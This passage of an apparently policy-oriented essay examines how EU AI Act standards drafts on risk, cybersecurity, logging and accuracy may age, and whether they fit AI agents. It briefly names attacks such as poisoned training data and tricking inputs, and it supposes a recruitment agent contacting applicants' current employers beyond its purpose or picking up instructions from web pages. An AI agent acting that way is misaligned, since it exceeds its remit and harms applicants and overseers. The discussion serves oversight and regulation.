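| Pass mark on a fixed AI test | Score at least 60% on a named benchmark | One or two new models |

EN 18286 consists mostly of company procedures. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, compares it with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and with ISO/IEC 42001. Neither older standard covers the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. A company will need those procedures whether its product runs on this year's model or one from 2030.

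Requirements that stay valid longer tend to leave more open. DIN's *AI Risk Management* explains that the risk management draft makes providers set objective criteria for acceptable risk but fixes no levels. That requirement could stay valid for decades, but two companies could follow it perfectly and reach opposite conclusions about the same screening program. A rule that relied on it alone would be up to date but would leave the acceptable level of risk largely undefined.

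The cybersecurity draft has the opposite problem. It gives companies the detail they lack by setting objective criteria for judging whether a security measure is good enough. CEN lists the attacks it covers, including poisoned training data, poisoned components and inputs that trick a model into making a mistake. Those categories are broad enough to last, but the particular attacks within them will change because attackers look for whatever the current tests miss.

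The table oversimplifies how quickly numerical thresholds become outdated. A pass mark on an AI benchmark becomes outdated quickly, as the rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam shows, but a limit on harm lasts longer. If a standard said that a screening program may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants from any group, that limit would mean the same thing however the program worked, though better technology might justify a stricter one.

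A committee can therefore keep a standard useful for longer by expressing limits as harm to people and putting the tests most likely to change in a separate document that can be replaced quickly. The project on accuracy and robustness seems to partly follow this approach, since it combines general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular fields. The datasets standard aims to work with any AI technology.

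### Do agents break the drafts' assumptions?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. Suppose an AI agent for recruitment reads 500 applications, searches the web for each applicant, writes to the promising ones and books interviews. A standard written for a program that only scores one application at a time might not fit this agent.

The logging draft covers the recruitment agent fairly well. It uses the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for varying degrees of autonomy and for decisions that affect physical or virtual environments, so the agent falls within it. The draft counts almost any change of state as an event, as well as any expected change that doesn't happen, and notes that events can form a sequence or a causal chain. The logs must let an authority reconstruct how the system was working and check that it stayed within its intended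 purpose. If the agent started contacting applicants' current employers, an adequate log would show it.

The draft's examples of events to log are less suited to agents. They include temperature readings, a device switching on or off, processor use and changes in prediction accuracy, which an engineer would monitor in a factory machine. The general section on events doesn't mention an agent's choice of tool, the messages it sends, or the instructions it picks up from a web page. The list isn't exhaustive, and the draft requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log, so a careful company would add these, but a careless one could follow the examples and record very little of what mattered.

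Agents also make it harder to tell when a product has changed. The draft includes events that might indicate a *substantial modification*, a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. An agent that saves notes may behave differently after six months even if nobody has changed the software. Whether that counts as a substantial modification could depend on how broadly the provider originally described the agent's behaviour.

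Accuracy tests are at greater risk. If the recruitment agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its steps are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Under a standard that measured accuracy one output at a time, the agent would still score 99%. Human oversight is also difficult, because agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Requiring a person to approve every step would remove most of that benefit, but someone who checked only the result might miss the step that went wrong.

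So the logging draft still applies to agents, though it fits them less well. A test of accuracy or oversight that assumed one input and one output would not work for agents at all, no matter how recently the committee had published it.

### Could AI tools speed up the drafting?

AI might help committees write standards faster, but the best evidence, which is indirect, suggests that speeding up work on the text itself would have a limited effect. In Huitema's 2018 sample, the average IETF document took 40 months, of which editing and publication took only three to four. An AI editor that did that work instantly would save about a tenth of the total. At a doubling time of 129 days, that saving equals about one of the nine AI doublings that would occur over the 40 months.

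Some of the problems authors face look easy for AI. Getting charts into the right format for one eight-page web standard was painful and took a lot of help from the editors. But the quickest document in the sample, at nine months, was an opinion piece. Experts had reviewed it privately before the first public draft, and it didn't need the consensus that a protocol does, which saved more time than better writing could have.

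AI may help more with the technical work that committees do between drafts. The TLS 1.3 group spent much of its time building test versions and analysing proofs, which rely on programming and mathematics, the fields where AI is improving fastest. The committee for the AI Act could use AI to run a proposed bias test on hundreds of systems before debating whether the test works.

AI could also prolong the arguments. A company that wants to delay a standard could use AI to write a thousand plausible comments on the draft in an afternoon, and under the normal rules the committee must address every comment.
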